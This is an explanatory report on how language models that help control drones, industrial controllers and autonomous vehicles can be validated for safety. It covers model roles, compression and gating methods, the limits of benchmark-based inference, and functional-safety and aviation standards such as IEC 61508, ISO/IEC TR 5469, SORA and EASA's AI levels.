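# Safety validation of language models in the control of drones, industrial controllers and autonomous vehicles

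## How language models take part in controlling drones, industrial plant and vehicles

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Engineers now connect such models to machinery, where the text can be an answer to a question, a program for a factory controller, a flight plan or the single word "land". Safety depends on the whole machine, so a safety claim is a claim that a named system, used in stated conditions, causes harm no more often than a stated limit. The model is one component of that system, usually added to a chain of control that already worked without it.

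### The chain of control in each sector

Most industrial plant runs on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), rugged computers that continuously repeat a short cycle called a scan. In each scan, the controller reads its sensors into memory, runs its program on those values and sets its outputs, such as a valve or a motor starter. A scan typically takes between about a millisecond and a few tens of milliseconds, and a watchdog timer halts the controller if a scan overruns. Supervisory systems with operators' screens sit above the PLCs, followed by site-wide systems for production and maintenance, with the business networks at the top. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other agencies, places small predictive models in the lower layers and language models mostly in the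 business networks.

Plants with serious hazards also have safety functions, designed to put the equipment into a safe state when a particular hazard arises, for example by stopping a pump. The standard IEC 61508 sorts these functions into four safety integrity levels according to how often they may fail dangerously.

A drone's autopilot is onboard software that estimates the aircraft's position and attitude and corrects the motors hundreds of times a second. A mission planner above it supplies waypoints, altitudes and actions such as taking a photograph. If the radio link drops or the battery runs low, the autopilot's own failsafes can land the aircraft or bring it home, regardless of what the planner is doing. A language model normally works at the planner's level. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes a system in which the model sequences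 commands over seconds and does not close any control loop itself.

The control system of an autonomous road vehicle usually has separate stages for perception, planning and actuation. Perception software turns camera, radar or laser data into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Planning software predicts where those objects will go and picks a path, and a controller converts the path into steering, braking and throttle commands many times a second. Some newer designs merge several of these stages into one neural network. Unlike pumps and most drones, a car moving at speed in traffic has no immediate safe state, because stopping in its lane is itself a hazard.

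### Four roles for a language model

Language models are most widely used commercially to write control code before the equipment runs. Siemens' *10 ways Industrial AI is changing how engineers work* describes the company's Eigen Engineering Agent, which writes PLC programs in Structured Control Language (a textual language) and ladder logic (a diagram language modelled on relay circuits), creates test routines and fixes compile errors. Siemens says more than 100 firms in 19 countries use it. In November 2026 the company announced a version for chemical, pharmaceutical and oil and gas plants that works separately from the running plant, with engineers deciding what moves to production. Because the model is not running when the plant operates, its mistakes become ordinary software faults, which engineers may have days or weeks to find by review and simulation. A fault they miss stays in the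 program, and the controller will execute it on every scan in which the inputs trigger it, perhaps for the first time years later.

A model can also advise the people who run or maintain equipment. The same Siemens agent answers plain-language questions about an existing plant, such as how a temperature signal reaches the shutdown logic. The engineers who ask these questions work at a desk, under less pressure than an operator responding to an alarm. In both cases, an error in the model's answer has to go unnoticed by a person before it affects the plant. How well this protects the plant depends on whether that person has the time and independent information to notice the error. CISA warns that language models can give operators fabricated information, and that people who rely on AI may lose the skill of running the plant by hand.

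A language model can choose plans or set-points (target values or limits) for a conventional controller to carry out. *LLM-Land* (Cai, Wu and Zhou, 2025) does this for drone landing. An image-captioning network describes the camera view in a sentence. A small language model reads this caption and entries from an onboard store of safety rules, then outputs whether the obstacle can move and the minimum altitude to keep. A model predictive controller, which repeatedly computes the best trajectory over a short horizon within given constraints, then plans around the resulting unsafe region. *PEACE* (2026) describes a related arrangement in which the model writes a complete mission plan in one pass and other software executes it.

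The conventional controller only partly protects the aircraft from the model. It will not command a turn that the drone cannot fly, but it follows a constraint whether or not it is correct. In 50 simulated landings per method, with a human figure moving near the landing path, the controller alone succeeded in 34%. Adding the language model without the store of rules reduced this to 6%, while adding both raised it to 96%.

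Finally, the model can issue commands directly while the equipment is running. In Ramos Silva and Burke's system, it calls functions such as "take off" or "fly to this point", reads the telemetry and chooses the next call. Models from five providers flew real quadcopters this way, inside netted cages and with a safety pilot holding a kill switch. No person reviews each command before it runs. Instead, a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks commands and can override them, refuses any that would cross a boundary or an altitude ceiling. For road vehicles, *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (2025) had models choose the driving action on a simulated highway, where they often stayed safe by slowing down or idling. Vision-language-action models map camera pixels and text directly to control commands, without a separate planner.

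A model's role matters at least as much as its error rate. If a model errs once in a hundred outputs, the errors are a nuisance to an engineer reviewing code it generated, but a drone that takes a new command from it every three seconds would receive a faulty one about every five minutes.

*When Large Language Models Meet UAV Projects* (Chen, Que and colleagues, 2025) compares research with practice in the use of language models for unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs, or drones). The team selected 74 papers from an initial 997 and sorted the models' work into nine tasks. Planning for a single drone appeared in 39% of the selected papers, generating control logic and commands in 36%, and interpreting natural-language instructions in 34%. The team also examined 1,509 GitHub projects and surveyed 52 developers in 15 countries. Researchers tended to pursue autonomy and complex integrated systems,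 while developers wanted stability, low cost and quick deployment.

Of the 52 respondents, 21 had tried to use a language model in a drone project, and the published percentages imply that four of those had deployed one. Among the 31 who had not tried, 55% said existing technology already met their needs, 52% said the models performed too poorly, and 45% cited security risks. Overall, 83% preferred a model that assists on board to one that controls the aircraft directly. The sample is small, and the deployment figure is probably out of date because models have improved a great deal since.

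### Saving resources and withholding doubtful outputs

A model that runs on the machine it controls has to fit a small computer. Renney, Trad and colleagues (2026), in *Cloud to Edge*, timed compact models on several such computers. On the graphics processor of an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, which has 8 GB of memory and drew 12–13 watts, a model with half a billion parameters produced 13.3 tokens a second and one with 3 billion produced 6.3. At the slower rate, a 20-token answer takes about 3.2 seconds, not counting the time to read the input. In that time a car at 100 km/h covers 88 metres, and a PLC with a 10-millisecond scan completes more than 300 scans. Developers can instead host the model elsewhere, as Ramos Silva and Burke did, but control then depends on a network link, and many industrial and defence sites do not let data leave the premises.

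Resource-saving methods reduce the computing time, memory, energy or tokens that a model needs. The main ones work as follows.

- Quantisation stores each weight (a number that the model learned in training) in fewer bits. Four bits allow 16 values where sixteen bits allow 65,536, so each weight moves to a nearby permitted value. *Compact LLM Deployment and World Model Assisted Offloading in Mobile Edge Computing* (2026) tunes the rounding to minimise ‖W − Q(W)‖², the summed squared difference between the original weights W and the rounded weights Q(W). This keeps the weights close to the originals; it does not directly measure what happens to the answers.
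- Pruning removes weights, or whole layers, that appear to contribute little.
- Early exit, as *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026) describes it, attaches extra output stages to intermediate layers and stops the computation once a criterion is met.
- Routing sends requests that look easy to a smaller model and keeps the large one for the rest.
- Caching reuses earlier work. Keeping the intermediate results for text that the model has already read should leave its output unchanged, while reusing an old answer for a merely similar request may not.
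- Token reduction shortens the prompt, the reasoning or the answer.

Developers often stack these. Cai and colleagues combined 4-bit quantisation with caching and a cap of 20 tokens on each answer.

Output gating uses an estimate of doubt about each output to decide whether to pass it on, withhold it, or send it to a person or a fallback. In the most common form, a score s estimates how likely the output is to be right, and the output passes if s reaches a threshold τ. Coverage is the share of cases that pass, and a missed error is a wrong output that passes. If a gate passes 700 of 1,000 outputs and 35 of those are wrong, coverage is 70% and there are 35 missed errors. Raising τ normally lowers both coverage and the number of missed errors, provided that the score separates right answers from wrong ones.

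The score can come from several sources. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, compare the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, the model's self-reported confidence, a separate model call that judges the answer, and a small classifier they trained on the model's internal state. Another approach samples several answers to the same input and measures how far they agree, but this multiplies the computation and so makes a deadline harder to meet. *RAG-Based Auto-Configuration for Industrial Fieldbus Devices* (2026) describes a tool that writes configurations for devices on a plant's control network and applies a gate before the model produces any output. The tool abstains if the best-matching documentation scores below 0.72 or if fewer than 80% of the technical identifiers in the retrieved text match a known vocabulary.

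Rule checks need no estimate of confidence. The altitude ceiling and boundary in Ramos Silva and Burke's server are rule checks, and *SAGE-LLM* (2026) checks a model's drone decisions against a control barrier function, a mathematical condition for keeping the aircraft within a safe set of states. A rule check establishes that an action is permitted, but not that it is right. For example, a drone can hover in the wrong place without leaving its permitted zone.

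Gates are attractive because people cannot review every output as fast as a machine produces it, and a gate is meant to send them only the doubtful ones. A doubtful configuration file can wait for a reviewer, but a moving vehicle needs a fallback that works immediately. Some methods both save computation and abstain from answering. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), for example, does both by ending unpromising lines of reasoning early.

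### General-knowledge benchmarks and the inference from them

Developers commonly use a general-knowledge benchmark, a fixed set of questions across many subjects, to show that a cheaper model is still a good one. The best known is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which has four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from the humanities, social sciences, sciences and professions. A program compares the model's choices with the answer key, and the score is the share correct, so guessing earns about 25%. Tests of gates often use similar material. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) uses ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, where the wrong options include popular misconceptions. Alves and Vermeersch drew about 98% of their answers from SQuAD, in which the answer lies in a supplied passage.

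All questions in such a set count equally, and none has a deadline. An answer also doesn't change the next question, whereas in a closed-loop test the system's outputs change the state of the plant or vehicle, and the system receives that new state as its next input.

In a typical result, from *Optimizing LLMs Using Quantization for Mobile Execution* (2025), quantisation shrank the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 from 6.00 to 1.88 GB and lowered its MMLU score from 64.2% to 61.8%. The paper describes this as preserving most of the model's capability. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) reports no loss for its 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, but starts from 59.9%. The two baselines differ by more than the losses either paper reports from quantisation, presumably because the versions or prompts differed, so small changes in these scores deserve some caution even as measures of general knowledge.

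The step from such results to drones, plant and vehicles rests on an inference with three premises:

1. The method keeps the model's accuracy on a general-knowledge benchmark.
2. If it keeps accuracy there, it keeps accuracy on control tasks.
3. If it keeps accuracy on control tasks, the controlled system stays safe.

For a gate, read "catches the model's wrong answers" in place of "keeps accuracy".

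Few papers set out the whole chain. More often, a paper runs a general test and then suggests a specific use. Alves and Vermeersch conclude that their framework makes automated agents safer and that others could adapt it to gate for "safety or compliance". *Universal Procedural Boundary Decision Map* (2026) offers a low-cost substitute for language models in fast decisions, including tripping a safety interlock. Renney and colleagues timed their boards on a single prompt, about why the sky is blue, before discussing drones and critical industries, though they state that they did not evaluate resilience or trust. Other papers explicitly warn against drawing such conclusions from a test, such as *Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents* (2026), which introduces a simulated drone benchmark and cautions that a strong score does not indicate readiness for real deployment.

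There is some reason to expect benchmark results to carry over to control tasks. The same weights serve both, so a change that barely affects answers about law and chemistry might also barely affect answers about waypoints. But sensor readings, coordinates and ladder logic look little like exam questions, and an average over 57 subjects could hide a loss concentrated in that material. Experiments can settle the question for each method.

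Inferring safety from accuracy is harder to defend, because accuracy measures how many errors occur, while harm depends on which errors occur, when they occur and what catches them. A correct command that arrives three seconds late may be as bad as a wrong one. The word "keeps" also only describes the altered model relative to the original. If nobody has shown that the original was safe in the role in question, preserving its accuracy, even perfectly, does not show that the altered model is safe.

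## What the rules and standards for industrial controllers require

Safety engineers in industrial plants start with a particular type of accident, set a limit on how often it may happen, and work out how reliable each protective device must be to meet that limit. Their main reference is IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) for safety functions that use electrical, electronic or programmable parts. It is deliberately generic, and other committees adapt it to their sectors. IEC 61511 is the version for the process industry, which includes refineries and chemical plants.

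### From a hazard to a target

A team first lists the plant's hazards under intended use and foreseeable misuse, then estimates how often each would cause harm and how serious that harm would be. It compares the estimated risk with a tolerable risk, which IEC (2022) defines as one that people accept in a given context under society's current values. If the risk is too high, the team removes the hazard by design where it can, then adds protective devices, and relies on warnings and instructions last. The team writes a specification for each safety function and assigns the function a share of the remaining risk reduction, which determines its safety integrity level (SIL).

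PR electronics, a maker of industrial signal devices, reproduces the bands below from the standards. Each band includes its lower limit and excludes its upper limit.

| Level | Function needed at most once a year: average probability that it fails when needed | Function needed more often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
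| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

An emergency shutdown usually belongs in the middle column, and an interlock that stops a machine whenever someone opens its guard belongs in the right-hand one. A rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour means about one dangerous failure in 114 years of continuous running. The bottom of the SIL 4 band is the lowest failure target that the standard allows for a single system. The voting draft of its third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), explains that these limits represent what relatively complex systems can currently achieve.

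The standard does not set the level a given hazard needs, so the plant's owner or a regulator has to decide what risk is tolerable. In a worked example with invented figures, a solvent tank overflows if its level controller fails, and the vapour could ignite and kill someone.

1. The controller fails in a way that overfills the tank once in 10 years, or 0.1 times a year.
2. An alarm then sounds, but in 1 case in 10 the operator does not stop the inflow in time.
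3. In 3 overflows out of 10, the vapour ignites with someone in reach.

Without further protection, the expected rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.003 fatal accidents a year. The owner tolerates at most 0.00001. A separate high-level switch that shuts the inlet valve may therefore fail at most about once in every 300 times it is needed (0.00001 ÷ 0.003 = 0.0033), which makes it a SIL 2 function.

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, accepts a layer as independent only if the designer can show that it shares no potential common cause of failure with the others. This condition matters even for a language model with no safety role. Suppose a model begins to choose the tank's level set-points, and overfilling rises to once a year. The switch is unchanged, but it must now fail no more than once in 3,000 demands, which is SIL 3. If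 the operator also asks the same model what the alarm means, and the model repeats its mistake, the alarm no longer counts as a separate layer. The target for the switch then becomes one failure in 30,000 demands, which is SIL 4.

### Random and systematic failure

The *ILO Encyclopaedia* distinguishes two kinds of safety system failure. Random hardware failures occur at unpredictable times and come from physical faults such as wear. Manufacturers can estimate their rate from large numbers of identical parts, so engineers can calculate whether a valve and its sensor meet a target. Systematic failures come from errors in specification, design, operation or maintenance. For example, a program with a wrong comparison fails every time a certain combination of inputs arises and works the rest of the time. A second controller running the same program fails at the same moment, so duplicating the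 hardware does not protect against the error.

Tests can find such errors, but they cover only the inputs someone thought to try, and confirming rates as low as those in the table takes a very large number of test hours. IEC's draft states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". The standard therefore requires developers to write down the software's safety requirements, design its architecture, test modules singly and together, validate the finished system and control every later modification. The techniques they must use depend on the SIL, and people with a prescribed degree of independence check the work. Developers who meet all the requirements may treat the numerical target as achieved.

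For software, then, a SIL is partly a convention. It rests on industry's experience that programs made in this way rarely fail dangerously, and that experience comes from programs that people wrote to a specification.

A language model's errors are systematic in this sense, because its weights do not wear out and replacing the computer does not remove the errors. They remain systematic even when the model's answers are sampled randomly, because the sampling is part of the design. But much of the prescribed process is hard to apply to a language model. The main international document on AI in safety functions is the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It describes how training data take the place of a specification in machine learning, so engineers cannot trace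 a particular behaviour back to a requirement. They also cannot test the protection against each hazard separately, because training examples added for one hazard may weaken what the model learned about another. Tests based on a program's structure lose much of their value too, because the structure of a neural network does not correspond to that of the problem.

Models that write control code are easier to accommodate, because engineers can put the finished program through the same process as code from a colleague. The model counts as an off-line support tool, which helps to make the software but does not run in the plant. IEC's 2026 final draft of the software part adds an annex of requirements for such tools, and aviation has a comparable rule on tool qualification. Tests on simulated plants measure how often generated PLC programs work, but a high success rate does not replace verifying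 the program, because the SIL depends on that verification.

### How the standards class AI

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which is still the published one, contains very little about AI. *AI at work (2021)* cites the standard's only rating of AI, which covers its use in error correction. The standard neither recommends nor advises against this use at SIL 1, and advises against it at SIL 2 to 4.

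TR 5469 goes much further, although it is a technical report and its guidance does not bind developers. It sorts applications on two axes, one of which is the usage level, or how close the AI comes to the safety function. The right-hand column below shows what each level means for a language model at the solvent tank.

| Usage level | Where the AI is | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, able to make its decisions automatically | The model decides when to shut the inlet valve |
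| A2 | In the safety system, unable to do so | The model diagnoses faults in the level switch |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | The model writes the shut-off program |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot | The model writes a diagnostic display for the switch |
| C | Outside the safety function, with a possible indirect effect on it | The model chooses level set-points |
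| D | Outside it, with no effect because of segregation and control of behaviour | The model summarises exported records |

The technology class describes how well existing methods can handle the AI. Developers can build and review class I technology entirely under existing functional safety standards. Class II technology also needs additional requirements and methods to cover what those standards do not. For class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk enough. These distinctions apply at levels A1 to C, where a class I component follows the existing standards, a class II component must also meet the additional requirements, and no accepted method covers a class III component. At level D, the existing standards are enough for all three classes.

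The report does not assign language models to a class, but it considers deep learning models "more likely" to be class II or III. A general-purpose language model would probably be class III if it took part in a safety decision, because it accepts almost any text as input, its training data cover far more than the plant, and its user seldom knows what they contain. A small model that takes inputs from a fixed list and chooses between two outputs could more plausibly be class II, especially if conventional software can override it. Under a strict reading of the table, a code-writing model in class III would have no route at level B1. The more plausible route in practice is to show that the code itself is safe, since the code can be class I even when the tool that drafted it is not.

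*Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, an article by the occupational safety researchers André Steimers and Thomas Bömer for the German standards commission KAN, criticised a draft of this scheme. Steimers and Bömer objected that the classes depend on compliance with safety standards, even though the report was written because those standards lacked AI content. They also objected that the classes ignore the features of the technology and the actual risk of the application. The objection is fair. A class III label means only that nobody has agreed on a method, so a new method could move a model into class II without any change to the model.

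The line between levels C and D may matter more in practice. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) presents a design for an advisory system for refuelling ships with hydrogen. It uses smaller statistical and neural models, not a language model. One stage estimates the size of a leak, and the next forecasts where the gas will spread and shows the operator confidence bounds. A conventional shutdown system closes the valves when the gas reaches its flammable limit, regardless of the forecast. Flehmig and colleagues put the advisory system at level D because no fault in it can prevent the shutdown.

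That argument is strong for the shutdown system but weaker for the frequency of accidents. The adviser is meant to let operators act before a shutdown becomes necessary, and TR 5469 gives a change in the demand on a safety system as its example of level C. Good advice would lower that demand, but bad advice could raise it, as the set-point model did at the tank. For a language model in class III, level D means that existing standards are enough, while level C means that no accepted method exists. An operator who wants level D for an adviser should therefore have to provide evidence of what people do with the advice, as well as of separate wiring.

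### What the report implies for cheaper or gated models

TR 5469 briefly covers quantisation and pruning. It notes some secondary benefits, but treats both as modifications to the system and calls for careful analysis of the risk of lost performance. IEC 61508 also has requirements for modifying safety software, and the final draft of its third edition adds some on regression testing, the repetition of earlier tests after a change. If a plant approved a model for a role and then compressed it, the approval would not automatically apply to the compressed model, even if the benchmark score stayed the same.

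According to the report, an evaluation can give a confidence interval for a model's maximum error rate only if the test data are sufficiently similar to the data the system will receive in use. General-knowledge questions do not meet that condition for plant control. The report also suggests giving rare, high-impact events more weight in the test data than their natural frequency would give them.

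For output gating, it accepts a model's own confidence as useful once someone has calibrated that confidence to a real probability, and warns that classifiers often fail silently by giving confident wrong answers. Developers of a monitor should establish which faults it detects, how those faults appear during operation, how well it performs and what happens after a detection. In a moving process, the monitor must also act while the process can still reach the safe state. At the tank, a gate that rejects a bad set-point after the solvent has passed the rim acts too late to prevent the overflow.

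The report's preferred remedy is an architecture that tolerates the AI's failure. A simpler non-AI controller can take over when a monitor finds a problem, or conventional software can confine the AI to a safe range of actions. Several different models can also vote, though this helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If the limits on the AI are too tight, it may add nothing to what the limiting software could do alone.

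### The third edition and its missing companion

The 2025 draft of IEC 61508 uses the technology classes to set its scope. It covers class I software on its own, and class II software only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification that is to succeed TR 5469. Neither route covers class III software, although developers may still apply a SIL to the hardware that runs it. A SIL certificate for that hardware would be valid, but a buyer could learn nothing from it about the model's decisions.

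Neither document was in force in early December 2026. Voting on IEC's 2026 final draft closed on 13 November, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The final draft's list of changes describes the AI content as a clarification of scope, with further references to external guidance, so the new edition will not itself contain a method for validating a neural network.

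A joint group of AI and functional safety committees is writing TS 22440 to set these requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, the first part covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI that helps to design or verify safety functions. Comments on the committee draft of the third part, which gives examples, closed in April 2026. In October, Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as a draft under development. A company that builds a class II safety function today can follow TR 5469 and the drafts, but it cannot claim conformity with a finished standard for the AI part.

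### The joint guidance of December 2025

In guidance issued on 3 December 2025, CISA and eight other agencies from seven countries state that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plant control, because it may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can fabricate information. The agencies set no SIL or error rate for such use, so there is no threshold that a better benchmark score could meet.

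The guidance groups AI uses by their level in the Purdue model, which numbers the layers of a plant. Level 0 covers sensors and actuators, level 1 the PLCs, level 2 the supervision of a single process or line, level 3 the systems for the whole site, and levels 4 and 5 the business networks. Language models in levels 4 and 5 may work on data exported from the plant.

AI may not meet the strict timing requirements of plant control, so the agencies want owners to test it for latency as they would any new equipment. Latency matters more if the AI takes an active part in control. The agencies also want owners to limit active control by AI unless a human is in the loop, since a problem can escalate before operators notice it. These demands conflict when a person has to approve each action, because approval adds delay. Human approval therefore suits slow decisions, such as changing a maintenance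 schedule, much better than decisions made at close to the speed of a controller's scan cycle.

Under the guidance, each AI-enabled process should also be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation, and owners should set the thresholds for doing so. Their safety procedures should cover the new ways the AI can fail and how to bypass it. Testing should begin on dedicated test equipment, then move to realistic non-production systems with hardware in the loop, before any trial in production.

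The document still allows many uses of AI. Small predictive models may run on a PLC to detect anomalies, balance loads or help maintain a known safe state. AI may recommend maintenance and advise operators at the site level. The agencies do not rule out AI that updates control logic, but they ask for safety thresholds, alternative sensor readings or points at which a person can intervene. A model that drafts code for an engineer to verify makes no safety decision while the plant runs, so the warning does not clearly apply to it. The document is also voluntary, so ignoring it would not in itself break a rule, though a regulator or court might well ask the owner to explain.

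### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), which is binding law, classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. That list does not include a solvent tank at a chemical works. AI in machinery can also come under the Act if it is a safety component of a product that already needs a third-party safety assessment.

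The scope of the category depends on the term "safety component". As adopted in 2024, the Act defines it as a part that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The second half of this definition could cover a language model that chooses pressures for a gas network, even if a separate system provides the emergency shutdown. The Act's preamble points to a narrower reading. It describes safety components as those that directly protect the infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the system to function, such as those that monitor water pressure. It excludes components that serve only cybersecurity.

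The EU AI Act requires providers of a high-risk system to manage its risks throughout its life, control the quality of its data, document it, enable logging and design it for human oversight. The system must also be appropriately accurate and robust, but the Act sets no figure comparable to a safety integrity level (SIL). Providers of systems for critical infrastructure assess their own conformity and are not required to use an outside body.

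Under the original Act, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products such as machinery from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest. The dates that now apply depend on whether and in what form that amendment became law, and can be found in the Act's current consolidated text.

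## What the rules and standards for drones and road vehicles require

A drone or a car meets different people, weather and traffic on every trip. Regulators therefore start from a description of where and how the machine will operate, and judge the safety evidence against that description.

### The SORA risk assessment for drones

European law sorts drone flights into three categories. Flights by small drones that stay low, in the pilot's sight and away from crowds are in the open category and need no authorisation. Flights about as risky as crewed aviation, such as those carrying passengers, are in the certified category. Most commercial flights beyond the pilot's sight are in the specific category, where the operator normally needs an authorisation based on a risk assessment. The usual method for this assessment is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) from the Joint Authorities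 for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of experts from national aviation authorities. JARUS released SORA version 2.5 in 2024.

SORA covers harm to people on the ground and collisions with crewed aircraft. The operator first describes the operation, including the volume of air in which the drone will stay and a buffer on the ground around it. The drone's size and speed and the highest population density in that area then give a ground risk class. These are the values for smaller drones:

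| People per km² | Up to 1 m across and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people involved in the flight | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

Suppose a utility wants to inspect a rural power line with a drone that is 1.8 metres across and flies at up to 20 m/s, below 120 metres and beyond the pilot's sight. A language model turns the engineers' written request into waypoints and revises them during the flight.

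1. At most 40 people per km² live along the route, so the ground risk class is 4.
2. The utility could subtract a point if it showed that a parachute makes an impact much less harmful. It claims no such credit, and the class stays at 4.
3. Air risk runs from ARC-a, where crewed aircraft are very unlikely, to ARC-d. Low flight over countryside in uncontrolled airspace is ARC-b.
4. The utility needs a way to detect and avoid other aircraft, at the lowest of three performance levels.
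5. Ground and air risk together give the specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), which the table below shows to be III.

| Final ground risk class | ARC-a | ARC-b | ARC-c | ARC-d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or lower | I | II | IV | VI |
| 3 | II | II | IV | VI |
| 4 | III | III | IV | VI |
| 5 | IV | IV | IV | VI |
| 6 | V | V | V | VI |
| 7 | VI | VI | VI | VI |

A ground risk class above 7 moves the flight into the certified category. JARUS pairs each SAIL with a rate at which the operator may lose control of the operation. This rate is about one loss in 10 flight hours at SAIL I and falls tenfold at each further level. The operator of the power-line flight may therefore lose control about once in 1,000 hours. If the utility sent the same drone, with the same model, over a town with 3,000 people per km², the ground risk class would be 6 and the air risk ARC-c. The flight would then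 be at SAIL V, which allows about one loss of control in 100,000 hours. Unlike a SIL, which applies to one safety function, a SAIL covers the whole operation, including crew and maintenance.

The SAIL sets how robustly the operator must meet each of 17 operational safety objectives, which cover areas such as crew training, maintenance, system design and outside services. A measure's robustness is the lower of two ratings, one for its strength and one for the quality of the proof that it works. Broadly, at low robustness the operator may declare that it meets an objective, at medium it must hold supporting evidence, and at high a competent third party must validate the claim. The objective on system safety and reliability must be met at low robustness at SAIL III and at high robustness at SAIL V. If the utility runs its language model in the cloud, the model would probably also count as an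 outside service that the flight depends on, which SORA covers in a separate objective.

SORA also requires containment, which means keeping the drone out of neighbouring areas, which may be more crowded. At the stricter containment levels, any software whose errors could directly send the drone beyond the buffer must follow a recognised development standard. A language model could hardly meet that condition, so an operator would normally use a simple independent geofence or a device that ends the flight. Runtime assurance under the standard ASTM F3269 is based on the same idea.

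SORA doesn't use a model's accuracy as an input. If the model picks the wrong pylon to photograph, the inspection fails but nobody is at greater risk. A waypoint beyond the boundary is dangerous only if nothing else stops the drone. An operator can therefore try to prove either that the model plans safely or that other systems will contain the drone, and containment is usually much easier to prove. However, containment doesn't prevent every accident, because a drone can descend onto a person without leaving its permitted volume.

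### US rules for flight beyond visual line of sight

Drone operators in the United States still fly under Part 107 of the federal aviation rules, which requires the pilot to keep the drone in sight. An operator who wants to fly farther needs a case-by-case waiver. According to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*, the proposed Part 108 would replace these waivers with a regulatory pathway for routine flights.

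Part 108 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its proposal on 7 August 2025, and the final text had been under White House review since 10 July 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that a 2024 law requires the final rule by 7 December. The agency had already missed an earlier deadline of 2 April, a date that DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) derives from an executive order.

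The main dispute is over right of way. The proposal would in some circumstances require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones, but not near airports or in the busiest controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened comments on this point in January 2026, and the Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the FAA's plans for preventing collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

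The proposal would also require operators to train their staff, keep detailed records and maintain cybersecurity policies. Manufacturers would declare that their aircraft comply with industry standards accepted by the FAA. Those standards will therefore largely determine what must be proven about a language model under Part 108, and some of them do not exist yet.

### EASA's levels of AI

SORA assesses a drone operation regardless of the technology that flies the drone. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is adding requirements for the AI itself, in both crewed and uncrewed aviation. EASA sorts AI systems by how decisions are divided between the system and people. In the table, the levels come from EASA (2026), and the sub-levels come from *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on EASA's guidance. The last column applies them to a language model on a drone flight.

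| Level | Role of the AI | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers or analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | The model labels inspection photographs in the background |
| 1 | Helps a person to perceive (1A) or to choose (1B) | The model drafts a route and the pilot decides whether to fly it |
| 2 | Acts under the oversight of a person, for that person's goal (2A) or as a partner with a shared goal (2B) | The model sends waypoints while the pilot watches and can override them |
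| 3 | Has full authority, with a person who steps in when alerted (3A) or with nobody involved (3B) | The model replans the flight alone and calls the pilot only if something goes wrong |

The levels describe authority, not possible harm, and the same software can be at more than one level. Ramos Silva and Burke's quadcopters flew with a safety pilot who had a kill switch, which would be roughly level 2. The same code would be level 3 if no one were watching.

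EASA has two sets of documents on AI. Its concept papers are non-binding guidance. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers machine learning at levels 1 and 2. EASA left language models for later issues. Proposed Issue 03, published on 3 June 2026, adds level 3, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and symbolic AI (reasoning over explicit rules and facts). Comments closed on 12 August, according to EASA.

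The other documents are draft rules. On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025) reports that the specifications cover levels 1 and 2 and techniques from machine learning to generative AI. EASA plans a second proposal in 2026 to apply this general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. Until the EU adopts such rules, EASA can impose the concept papers' objectives on a particular project through special conditions.

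### What AI assurance asks for

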